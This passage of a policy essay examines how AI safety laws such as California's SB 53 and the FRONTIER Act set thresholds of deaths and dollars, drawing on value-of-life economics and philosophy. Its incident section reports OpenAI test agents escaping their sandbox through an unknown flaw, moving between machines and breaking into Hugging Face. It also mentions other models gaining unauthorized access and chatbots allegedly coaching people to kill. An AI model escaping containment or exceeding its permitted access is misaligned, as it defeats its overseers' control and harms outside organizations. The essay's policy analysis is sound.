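He takes 0.01 as a cautious figure for effectiveness, meaning that 1% more spending would lower the risk by 0.01% of its level. The risk is 1%, and the value of life is 180 years of consumption ($10 million ÷ $56,000). Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of output on reducing the risk.

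Jones's full model drops the constant VSL. As people spend more on safety, they have less to live on, and each further dollar becomes harder to give up. The model also assumes that spending achieves less as the easiest work gets done. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of catastrophe in ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for the ten years. A shortcut formula that mostly ignores these two effects gives 40%, so simple multiplication can be badly misleading at this scale.

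Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year, or about $6,900 per person. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly those where the risk was very low and money did little to reduce it.

None of these results depends on future generations, which the main calculations leave out. The results depend more on how well safety spending works than on the exact VSL. With half the VSL, $5 million, optimal spending in the main case is still 8.3% of output, but if money could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half, optimal spending would be zero. There are no data on how much a billion dollars of safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. Jones makes a good case that the stakes justify a very large budget if the money would help, but the 8.1% figure is an average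 over assumptions about whether it would.

### When lost income costs lives

Dollars can also be converted into deaths, because losing money can cause deaths. People with less income buy less medical care, older cars and poorer housing. James Broughel and Viscusi, in *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (2021), estimated that one person can be expected to die for about every $109 million that society has to divert from other uses. At that rate, a loss of $1 billion causes about nine deaths (1,000 ÷ 109).

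The reasoning builds on the value of a statistical life (VSL). If people would spend about $10 million to prevent one death, and about 10 cents of each extra dollar goes towards reducing their risk of dying, then a $100 million loss cuts that spending by $10 million and causes one death. The result depends on the method. In 1999, Randall Lutter, John Morrall and Viscusi estimated that a loss of $15 million causes one death, a lower figure partly because they allowed for the effect of income on habits such as smoking. Prices have roughly doubled since then, so their estimate is about $30 million in today's money, and a $1 billion loss would cause about 33 deaths.

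On either estimate, a loss of exactly $1 billion would cause too few deaths to also meet SB 53's casualty measure. On the newer estimate, the loss would have to reach about $5.6 billion (51 × $109 million). Courts are unlikely to accept that these deaths arose from a single incident, since they would be spread over a whole country and nobody could identify the victims. There is also evidence against applying these figures to a sudden shock, because death rates in rich countries often fall during recessions, when people drive less and factories pollute less.

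The nine deaths are consistent with the 70 in the table of official values. The nine are the deaths that losing $1 billion would cause, while 70 is the number of deaths that people would regard as about as bad as that loss, at $14.2 million per death. Adding the value of the nine deaths to the $1 billion would count some harm twice, because people value money partly for the protection it buys.

### Benefits against catastrophic risk

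Unlike SB 53, the FRONTIER Act comes close to requiring a conversion between deaths and dollars. Under the U.S. House bill text, a developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The test would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Independent organizations licensed by the Commerce Department would carry out the assessments.

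Suppose a model is likely to bring $40 billion of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 500,000 people. The expected toll is 5,000 deaths, which comes to $71 billion at the Transportation value and $33 billion at HHS's low value. The model fails at the first value, because the expected harm exceeds the benefits, and passes at the second. An assessor could defend either value by citing a federal agency.

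The bill doesn't mention dollars, and an assessor could avoid them if the benefits were also lives. The assessor could directly compare the 5,000 expected deaths with the 8,000 people a model would save by speeding up medical research. But many of the benefits that companies advertise are hours of work saved and products sold, and there is no natural way to convert those into an equivalent number of deaths. An assessor could weigh them by judgment alone. However, an organization must submit its planned metrics and methods to get a license, and the department would have difficulty reviewing a method with no stated way of comparing these benefits with deaths.

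The threshold also biases the comparison toward benefits, because benefits of any size count, while harm counts only if a single incident could exceed 50 casualties or $1 billion. If a model were likely to cause ten separate grid attacks, each with 40 deaths and $900 million of damage, the total of 400 deaths and $9 billion would not count against the model.

An economist would also object that the FRONTIER Act's test compares total benefits with total expected harm. If a model brings $100 billion of benefits and $71 billion of expected harm, the developer's precautions are acceptable under the test. Yet another safeguard might cost $1 billion and halve the expected harm, preventing $35.5 billion of it. Jones's method would require that safeguard because it is based on what the next dollar of safety spending achieves, but the FRONTIER Act's test would not. The Act's test would also allow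 weaker safeguards for more useful models.

The bill directs the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for the assessments, so the department could resolve part of this. It could prescribe a single VSL, as the Department of Transportation does for its own analysts, and require assessors to show how their conclusions change at the high and low ends of the range.

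## Objections to weighing lives against money

If the Commerce Department prescribed a single value of a statistical life, assessments under the FRONTIER Act would be more consistent. But some people object to converting deaths into dollars at all, and others doubt that a billion dollars of small losses could ever be as serious as 50 deaths.

### No common measure

Philosophers call two goods incommensurable if no common measure applies to both. Someone who thinks this of lives and money can argue against a paired threshold as follows:

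1. To treat a number of casualties and a sum of money as equally serious, a legislature needs a common measure for them.
2. Lives and money have no common measure, because people rightly value them in different ways.
3. SB 53 treats 51 deaths and a $1.01 billion loss as equally serious, since it attaches the same duties to both.
4. So SB 53 depends on a comparison that nobody can justify.

Elizabeth Anderson defended the second premise in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). In her view, people owe one another respect, while money and ordinary goods are for use, and only things for use should have prices. She also doubted the wage studies behind the VSL. A mother who takes a dangerous job to feed her children is meeting an obligation to them, so her wage is poor evidence of what she thinks her life is worth.

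Joseph Raz defined incommensurability more exactly in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Two options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. Suppose someone thinks a $1 billion theft is neither better nor worse than an attack that kills 50 people. If the two were equally bad, stealing one more dollar would make the theft worse than the attack. Hardly anyone would accept that, so the two are not equally bad.

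Lives and money have no precise exchange rate, but people can still compare them roughly. Fifty deaths are clearly worse than the loss of $1,000. HHS's low and high values per life put 50 deaths between $330 million and $1.075 billion. If a financial loss falls within that range, adding one dollar to it doesn't determine whether it is worse than 50 deaths.

Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling made a more political case in *Priceless* (2004). They wanted governments to decide how much protection people deserve by debating rights, fairness and what is technically possible, without putting a dollar value on deaths. They did not mean that a government should spend unlimited sums to save each life.

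Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who ran the White House office that reviews regulations under President Obama, has answered arguments like these in several books. He points out that every safety budget has a limit, so governments trade lives against money whether or not they admit it. If they hide the rate, they can make bad trades without noticing. Suppose an agency adopts a $100 million rule that prevents five deaths and rejects another $100 million rule that would prevent 50. Choosing the second rule instead would save 45 more people at no extra cost. In 1996, Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated that the United States could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year by moving existing spending to the measures that saved the most lives per dollar. Heinzerling objected that many of the measures in their data had never taken effect, so much of the money had never been spent and could not be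 moved.

Sunstein is right about hidden rates, but the example doesn't show that agencies must fully convert deaths into dollars. The agency can tell that the second rule is better by comparing the cost per death prevented. It needs a value for each death, or at least a limit on spending, when it decides whether to spend another $100 million at all.

Hidden rates are common in industry too. *AI and Process Safety Ethics*, an essay on industrial safety, describes a typical chart for ranking hazards that puts a fatality on the same level as a loss of at least $10 million. Companies often inherit such figures from older charts or copy them from competitors, and the teams that use the charts rarely discuss the figures.

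The objection that lives and money are incommensurable applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act's balancing test than to a paired threshold such as SB 53's. Someone who agrees with Anderson could accept SB 53's two measures as separate reasons for concern, but could not accept a test that weighs a company's product sales against expected deaths.

### Three dollars each

If a $1 billion loss is spread evenly over 330 million Americans, each loses about $3. Someone could object that nobody has a serious complaint about losing $3, that adding more people doesn't make anyone's complaint more serious, and that such a loss therefore can't be as bad as 50 deaths.

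T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) contains a well-known case that supports this objection, which Hart (2022) quotes in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end, his injury won't get worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon asks whether it matters if one million or a hundred million people are watching. Many philosophers think it doesn't, and that someone should rescue Jones at once.

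If the number of viewers doesn't matter, the number of people who lose $3 presumably doesn't either. But a strict rule against adding up smaller harms goes too far. As Hart points out, a rescuer who always helped the person with the most at stake would save one person from death rather than millions from becoming paraplegic. Similarly, if the $1 billion loss falls on a town of 5,000 people, each loses $200,000, which for many is their home and savings. None loses as much as a person who dies, so under the rule, ruining the whole town would be less serious than a single death.

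Alastair Norcross takes the opposite view, that enough small harms can outweigh a death. In *Comparing Harms*, he considers whether it could be permissible to kill an innocent person to relieve a vast number of headaches. In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), he argues that most people are already committed to such trades. They would agree that one death is less bad than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since that risk would kill five people on average. They would also agree that it is less bad for those five million people to run the risk than to each have a day-long headache. It follows that one death is less bad than five million such headaches.

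The same argument works for the $3 loss, using the Transportation Department's VSL of $14.2 million:

1. A 1-in-5-million risk of death is worth $2.84 to each person ($14.2 million ÷ 5 million), so all 330 million people would rather run that risk than lose $3.03.
2. The risk would kill about 66 people (330 million ÷ 5 million), and 51 deaths are less bad than 66.
3. So 51 deaths are less bad than everyone losing $3.03.

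An opponent could reject the second step because 51 people who are certain to die have far stronger complaints than people who each run a tiny risk. But that means preferring 66 expected deaths to 51, which is hard to defend before an attack, when nobody knows who the 51 are. Each American then has about a 1-in-6.5-million chance of being among them, so the choice is between two small burdens that everyone shares. Norcross's argument is therefore most persuasive when a developer is assessing a future danger, as SB 53 requires. A weakness of the first step is that it assumes a value taken from studies of much larger risks at work still holds for a risk of 1 in 5 million.

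Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) defends the same conclusion with the example of coal mining. Some miners will die horribly so that other people can have heat and electricity, yet few people think they must therefore give up electricity. The example is less persuasive than Norcross's argument because heating in winter is not a trivial benefit.

*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve 2014) proposes a middle position. *On Limited Aggregation* sets out its steps. A person's claim to help is stronger the more help would benefit them and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. The rescuer adds up the claims that count and helps the side with the larger total. Voorhoeve counts a smaller claim if, roughly, the person who has it could permissibly put their own interest ahead of the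 other person's.

It would be wrong for anyone to keep $3 instead of saving a stranger's life, so the 330 million claims don't count and preventing the 50 deaths takes priority. The ruined town is harder to judge. A family that could rebuild its savings in ten years may not have a claim strong enough to count against a death, but a retired couple who would be homeless for the rest of their lives might, and 5,000 claims as strong as the couple's could together outweigh 50 deaths.

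Insurance can turn a concentrated loss into a widely shared one. If insurers cover a town's $1 billion loss and recover the money by charging every American $3, nobody is ruined, and on Voorhoeve's view the loss can no longer be weighed against any deaths. Under SB 53, the damage is $1 billion either way. Large corporate losses are often spread among shareholders in a similar way. The NotPetya attack cost Merck $1.3 billion, or about 50 cents for each of its roughly 2.7 billion shares.

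A legislature that agreed with Voorhoeve could count only losses above, say, $10,000 per person. The 40,000 frauds of $30,000 each would still count, but the $3 losses would not. Most of Merck's loss would not count either if the law treated it as a loss to shareholders.

Limited aggregation can also give inconsistent advice, as Hart, in *Limited Aggregation’s Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, explains in discussing an objection by Joe Horton. Suppose that 200 ruined families outweigh one death, and that a $5,000 loss is too small to count against a death but large enough to count against ruin. A government that can stop only one of two attacks should then:

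- stop an attack that kills one person, even if the other costs a million people $5,000 each;
- stop an attack that ruins 200 families, even if the other kills one person.

Now suppose the government can stop either both of the attacks it chose to stop or both of those it didn't. Each pair would cause one death, so on some versions of the view the deaths cancel out. The million losses of $5,000 then outweigh the 200 ruined families, and the government should stop the two attacks it previously chose not to stop. Other versions avoid this reversal but produce different ones. Hart argues that this problem does not defeat the view. Full aggregation avoids the problem, but it lets enough $3 losses outweigh any number of deaths.

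### Cheap houses

Measuring damage in dollars gives more weight to the same destruction where property costs more. If houses are worth $500,000 each, an attack passes $1 billion when it destroys 2,001 of them. If they are worth $100,000 each, it has to destroy 10,001. The objection is that the law protects people in the cheaper houses less because their property is worth less, even though they need a home just as much.

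Losing a given sum also hurts poor people more. White House guidance from 2023, since rescinded, let agencies give extra weight to poorer people's gains and losses. Under its suggested formula, a dollar matters about 9.5 times (5 to the power of 1.4) as much to someone with a fifth of the typical income. With that weight, a loss of about $105 million in a town that poor would count as $1 billion. Voorhoeve's principle also gives stronger claims to people who are worse off.

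The objection that a dollar threshold favors rich places is less serious for SB 53 because the law's duties apply to models. The danger to an expensive city is enough to put attacks on power grids in a developer's framework, and safeguards that prevent its model from attacking grids protect poorer cities too. The objection would be very serious for a law on flood defenses, since a wall around a rich town does nothing for a poor one.

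The objection still applies to dangers found mainly in poor places, such as an attack on a mobile payment system that only low-income countries use. It also applies after an incident, when the duty to report may depend on actual losses. A legislature could deal with both problems by adding a third measure that would mean the same thing everywhere, such as 2,000 households made homeless.

### "Acceptable" deaths in Anthropic's draft

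A draft federal bill from Anthropic brought some of these arguments to a wider public. Politico published it on 16 October 2026, after the company had circulated it in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk above California's two figures. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control.

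Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, accused Anthropic's executives of thinking a new model was worth exactly 50 deaths. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) made a similar accusation in its headline. Civic Shout's petition *Tell Congress* did acknowledge that the threshold concerned predicted harm, not actual deaths, but objected that nobody would let drug companies decide how many people a drug must harm before regulators can stop it.

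Johnstone divided $1 billion by 50 and concluded that Anthropic values a life at $20 million. The arithmetic is right, but the company took both figures from California law, and the ratio between them is not a price for each life. If it were, it would be higher than the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation uses.

The charge about acceptable deaths wrongly assumes that a law accepts any harm it doesn't give officials a particular power to prevent. Neely (2026) makes this point in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, while also asking whether a company should draft the test for its own industry. A fire department that sends helicopters only to fires larger than 100 acres isn't approving of smaller fires if it still sends trucks to them.

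Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the threshold would neither absolve companies of liability nor restrict the government's other tools (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). But Stanciuc reports that the draft would bar any other agency or official from suspending a model, which would restrict those tools.

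One way to test the charge that thresholds license harm below them is to compare what anyone could do about a model likely to kill 40 people before and after each law takes effect. SB 53 doesn't remove any existing power to stop the model or any right to sue. Anthropic's draft would preserve the families' right to sue but might prevent officials from stopping the model before anyone died. Illinois's SB 3444 would also have let these families sue, but it would have taken that right away from many victims of attacks with 100 or more casualties. Of the three, it comes closest to licensing harm, though above its threshold rather than below it.

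Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to prevent the release of a dangerous model. Mowshowitz adds that the government can already take a model down before arguing about it, and that it did so in an ad hoc way with Anthropic's Fable 5. Cimino says that national security powers and export controls would remain, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) likewise cautions that other legal routes might stay open. The critics are wrong that the draft would permit a company to kill 50 people, but they have a much better case that it would make some smaller disasters harder to prevent.

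Lowering the casualty threshold would solve only part of the problem. According to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), officials would also have to show that the threat was imminent and that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Even with a threshold of five casualties, they might be unable to stop a model likely to kill hundreds of people at some unknown time in the next year.

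Cimino acknowledged that it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the draft would have overridden too much state law, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). He said that regulation should allow companies to delay or even stop a model's release if it could pose serious safety risks, and that federal rules should mainly set a minimum. Lifting the ban on other officials taking action would answer much of the complaint about acceptable deaths, even if the threshold stayed at 50.

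## Weapons attacks and infrastructure disruption under one definition

Like SB 53, Anthropic's draft bill applied the same two figures to bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape control. Events in this shared category can differ enormously, as three invented cases show:

- Terrorists release a toxic gas that a model's expert help enabled them to make. Sixty people suffer serious injuries and nobody dies.
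- A model acting alone breaks into the control systems of several factories and destroys $2 billion of machinery. Nobody is hurt.
- An extremist engineers a virus with a model's expert help, and the outbreak kills a million people.

Each case is a single incident that involves conduct on SB 53's list, so all three meet the definition. The table compares each case with the threshold it passes and gives a rough dollar value, using the federal figures of $1.49 million for a serious injury and $14.2 million for a death.

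| Case | Harm | Multiple of the threshold | Rough value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical release | 60 serious injuries | 1.2 | $89 million |
| Cyberattack | $2 billion of property | 2 | $2 billion |
| Engineered outbreak | 1 million deaths | 20,000 | $14.2 trillion |

By this accounting, the cyberattack is about 22 times as bad as the chemical release, and the outbreak is about 7,100 times as bad as the cyberattack. A fixed value per death is only a rough guide for a disaster as large as the outbreak, but no plausible correction would make the three cases similar in severity.

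These dangers nevertheless trigger almost the same duties. A large developer must plan for each danger, publish a summary of its assessment and report the event within 15 days. The one difference is the 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to people, which would apply to the outbreak, and to the gas while it was still spreading, but probably not to the wrecked machinery.

The fines don't increase with the harm either. *California SB 53* (2025) bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million. If a developer's only violation was failing to report the outbreak, the largest possible fine would be $1 per death. The developer could still face far larger claims under other laws, which SB 53 leaves in place.

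### The case for one category

Disasters can be hard to classify by weapon. Suppose a model acting alone hacks a chlorine plant and opens its valves, and the gas seriously injures 60 people in the next town. The method is a cyberattack, but the injuries are those of a chemical attack. Under SB 53, an official doesn't have to choose between the two, because 60 serious injuries are enough either way. The early draft of SB 1047 set a different measure for each danger, so the classification could have determined whether the incident met the threshold, which for a cyberattack was $500 million of damage.

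A shared category also lets a legislature include cyberattacks and autonomous conduct without first showing that they could kill as many people as a biological weapon. Separate casualty and damage figures for each of the three kinds of conduct SB 53 lists would require six numbers instead of two. Legislators have published no reasons for the two they chose, so six would probably have been even harder to defend. With one definition, the Office of Emergency Services can also use one reporting form and one set of deadlines.

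A shared threshold is reasonable even if the three cases are not equally bad, provided that somebody distinguishes between them afterwards. Hospitals similarly admit people with strokes and people with broken legs through the same emergency department, then treat them differently.

SB 53 leaves that sorting to the companies. It allows a framework to include several tiers of capability but doesn't require them. The legislature found that safety will depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this finding is a statement of principle, and the law's duties don't increase with the scale of the risk.

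### What the shared category leaves out

The missing information about scale can affect whether a danger counts. Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that its model will contribute to the chemical release and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will contribute to the outbreak. The expected harm is six serious injuries from the release (10% of 60) and 100 deaths from the outbreak (1 million ÷ 10,000). SB 53 covers only "material" risks. If "material" refers to probability alone, an analyst could include the release and leave out the outbreak.

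There is a good legal argument against that reading. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about what companies must tell their shareholders, the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If California courts applied that test, the size of a harm above the threshold would matter, because a very large harm could be material even at a very low probability. Until a court decides, developers can choose either reading.

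Some harms can also be undone. The factory owner can buy new machines, perhaps with insurance money, and reopen within a year or two, but the deaths from the outbreak are permanent. The hazard domain doesn't always predict whether a harm is reversible. Some victims of the gas will recover fully and others never will, and a cyberattack that erases the only copy of a country's land records could do permanent damage.

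An outbreak also keeps growing after the attack ends. If infections double every four days, they grow about 13-fold in 15 days (2 to the power of 3.75) but only about 19% in one day. A fast report therefore helps far more with an outbreak than with a gas that disperses within hours. Malware can also spread by itself, as NotPetya did, but a software patch can protect a computer almost as soon as it is installed.

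The definition also leaves out intent. A terrorist who can't get an answer from one model will try another model or a textbook, so a developer has to expect attackers to work around its safeguards, which isn't true of ordinary software faults. Autonomous models blur this distinction. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, but the agents kept looking for a way out of their test environment until they found one.

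These differences determine which safeguards help. A developer can guard against the chemical release and the outbreak by training its model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers and closing suspicious accounts. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can stockpile vaccines. Almost none of this would stop a model that attacks factories on its own. Useful measures against that include limiting what the model can reach, monitoring what it does, having a reliable way to shut it down, and keeping backups at the factories. A company could have excellent safeguards against one danger and almost none against the other, and an outsider could not tell which from the term "catastrophic risk".

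### A list of methods inside a test of size

SB 53's definition depends on how the harm is caused as well as how large it is. If a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 51 people, the attack qualifies, but a truck bomb made with the same help that kills 200 doesn't, because ordinary explosives aren't on the list of covered conduct. An attack by a swarm of armed drones would also fall outside the definition if a person designed the swarm with a model's help and then directed it.

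SB 53's list of weapons does not include guns, so a shooting by a person would not meet its definition even with more than 50 casualties. British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

There are reasonable grounds for leaving out guns and bombs. Police and prosecutors already deal with them, and the knowledge needed to use them is easy to find, so a model's help adds less danger. The list also keeps the law from covering every large crime in which someone consulted a chatbot. But these reasons concern what AI changes rather than how bad the outcome is. A reader who sees only the term "catastrophic risk" and the two figures would reasonably expect the truck bomb to count.

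The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a different list, which includes a "cyber weapon" alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a criminal used a model's help to build malware and then directed the $2 billion attack on the factories, the attack would probably qualify under the federal bill. It probably wouldn't qualify under SB 53, because a human directed it.

This closes a large gap, but the bill doesn't define a cyber weapon. Unlike nerve agents, working attack code has an everyday use, because security staff write it to test their own networks. A thief could use the same code to break in. The bill also replaces California's "expert-level assistance" with help that is "not publicly available", which could include simple help that nobody had published. The help counts only if it could contribute to more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, which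 rules out the most absurd results. But a developer would still need to know whether to treat a tool that finds software flaws as a weapon.

The addition also groups CBRN weapons, which can generally kill large numbers of people, with cyberattacks, most of which cause financial losses but no deaths. Drafters concerned mainly with deaths would have had little reason to combine them, so the federal list depends even more than California's on the damage measure.

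### How OpenAI separates the domains again

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also covers the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, starts from 50 fatalities and $1 billion, then defines three tiers of model capability separately for each of three domains. The table summarizes the upper two tiers.

| Domain | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Develops attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks by itself |
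| CBRN | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole biological process without human help |
| Loss of control | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection in tests | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't reliably rule out evasion |
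| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None yet |

OpenAI's tiers, like Google DeepMind's capability levels, describe things an engineer can test, and none of them mentions deaths or dollars. OpenAI uses the harm figures to set out what it is trying to prevent and the tiers to guide its decisions about particular models.

The shared tier numbers could mislead readers, because the framework doesn't claim that Tier 3 in cyber offense is as dangerous as Tier 3 in CBRN, and there is no reason to expect it to be. The tier descriptions also measure different things. Tier 2 for CBRN compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021, while Tier 2 for loss of control compares the model with a human expert.

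OpenAI compares threats by size within the CBRN domain, and it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe. A paired threshold leaves out this information about size, which affects where the company focuses its work. OpenAI mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats, and it explains that a nuclear weapon requires hard-to-get materials and classified knowledge.

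Manipulation fits the harm figures poorly. OpenAI's examples include influence operations and election interference, which could change a country's government without injuring anyone or damaging property. SB 53's list of conduct also omits manipulation. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of learning to assess these risks, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

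Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) argue for an even wider set of domains in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. They discuss eight categories, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption, and recommend that developers identify the types of harm in each and model how severe they could be. They also object to definitions built around single catastrophic events, because these omit damage that accumulates slowly, such as the decline of democratic norms. This is a sound criticism of any policy that covers only catastrophes, but a less persuasive reason to widen SB 53's definition, since a report filed within 15 days of an incident can do little about a trend that develops over ten years.

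The FRONTIER Act would bring some of this separation into law by having the Commerce Department set up procedures for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks. The panels would advise on which organizations get a license to assess developers. Experts in different fields, such as virology and network engineering, would then have separate roles in enforcing a single definition.

### Risk models in deaths and in dollars

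People who estimate these risks also tend to use a different unit for each domain. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies expert predictions, asked biosecurity specialists for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when they assumed that AI models could match a leading team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on models and mandatory screening of DNA orders.

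The rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000), worth about $17 billion at the Transportation Department's value. These estimates are opinions about an event with few precedents, so they are a better measure of the specialists' concern than of how often such epidemics would occur. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates for rare catastrophes often give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

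For cyberattacks, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published a set of models in December 2025 that divide the danger into steps. The basic calculation is

attackers × attempts each × chance of success × loss per success = yearly loss

As an example with invented figures, suppose 50 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $30 million. That gives 20 successful attacks and $600 million in losses a year. If AI doubles the chance of success, the yearly loss rises to $1.2 billion.

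Much of the difference between the biological and cyber results comes from what each one counts, so a value of a statistical life is not enough to compare them. The extra biological harm of $17 billion is about 28 times the extra cyber harm of $600 million. The biological figure counts only epidemics above 100,000 deaths, while the cyber figure adds up dozens of ordinary crimes.

Neither number gives the probability relevant to SB 53, which is the chance that a single incident causes more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion of damage. The epidemic in the forecast is about 2,000 times the casualty threshold, so the forecast gives no probability for an attack that kills 500 people. In the cyber example, annual losses exceed $1 billion, although no single attack comes close to that amount. A developer would need the chance of one extremely costly attack, which can't be calculated by multiplying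 averages.

Such models are still useful for choosing safeguards. According to the forecast, two measures together could remove 1.1 of the 1.2 percentage points of added biological risk. Analysts can use a cyber model to compare reducing the number of attempts with reducing the loss from each success. Each analysis covers only one domain, so it doesn't require converting deaths into dollars.

### The incidents of 2026

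None of the AI incidents made public in 2026 is known to have met SB 53's definition. The July attack on Hugging Face came closest on conduct. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure their full ability. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that linked the test environment to the internet. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with open internet access, then broke into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials. The attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions in a matter of hours. Mission Local reported that about 700 agents took part.

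The agents were meant to hack only inside the test, so the attack seems to fit SB 53's list, but the known harm was far too small to qualify. The agents would have passed the damage threshold if, for example, they had destroyed $25,000 of data belonging to each of 50,000 customers, a total of $1.25 billion.

The law excludes evaluations only in its reporting rule on deceptive models, and that exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, so KQED overstates the exclusion when it says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. If the agents had caused $1.25 billion of damage during the test, the test would not have excused OpenAI from reporting it.

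A lawyer could also argue that the attack was reportable without such losses. SB 53 requires a report of "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If agents with these abilities posed a foreseeable and material risk of a billion-dollar attack before the test, that risk arguably materialized when they broke into Hugging Face, even though the harm was small. The more natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materializes only when the catastrophe happens, and both the state's emergency office and Arnold and Llerena took that view.

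The same event looks more worrying under OpenAI's capability tiers. One of the company's examples for the highest cyber tier is autonomously finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities, which the agents did. The full description requires a model to do this in many well-defended critical systems, and one escape doesn't show that it can. But someone tracking only deaths and financial losses would consider the incident minor and miss the warning about the agents' capabilities.

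Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the other known incidents, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' systems and OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. The attack didn't meet that bill's main numerical thresholds either, so his claim must depend on its other provisions.

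Chatbots may have contributed to deaths in ways that the definition excludes. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT coached people to kill themselves or others. Even if the states proved this for more than 50 deaths, the definition would exclude them because they would be separate incidents and coaching a person is not on its list of conduct.

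California's response to the July attack shows how much a state can do when harm falls below the threshold. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that its practices endanger the public and that its promises about safety are deceptive. The suit relies on public nuisance law, which doesn't require 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. Bonta wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, which could cost far more than SB 53's fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has found.

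California is also preparing new AI safety regulations. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop them in September (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*), and in November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

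Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Bonta has counted 80 known incidents at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times. If the rest were also too small to report, the state's first summary could leave out all 80.

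## Severity scales in safety engineering and national risk assessment

SB 53 has a single cutoff, so 60 serious injuries and a million deaths fall into the same category. Safety engineers and emergency planners have long used severity scales, whose several levels can separate such cases. They still have to decide how many deaths to rank at the same level as a given financial loss. Some list deaths and losses in parallel columns and use the worse of the two to set the level. Others score each kind of harm and then combine the scores, and a few convert all harms into money.

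### The worst column decides

Engineers who design American military equipment follow MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012). The current text dates from September 2023, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense purchasing. An accident is "catastrophic" under the standard if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million. The next category, "critical", includes accidents that could put at least three people in hospital or cost between $1 million and $10 million.

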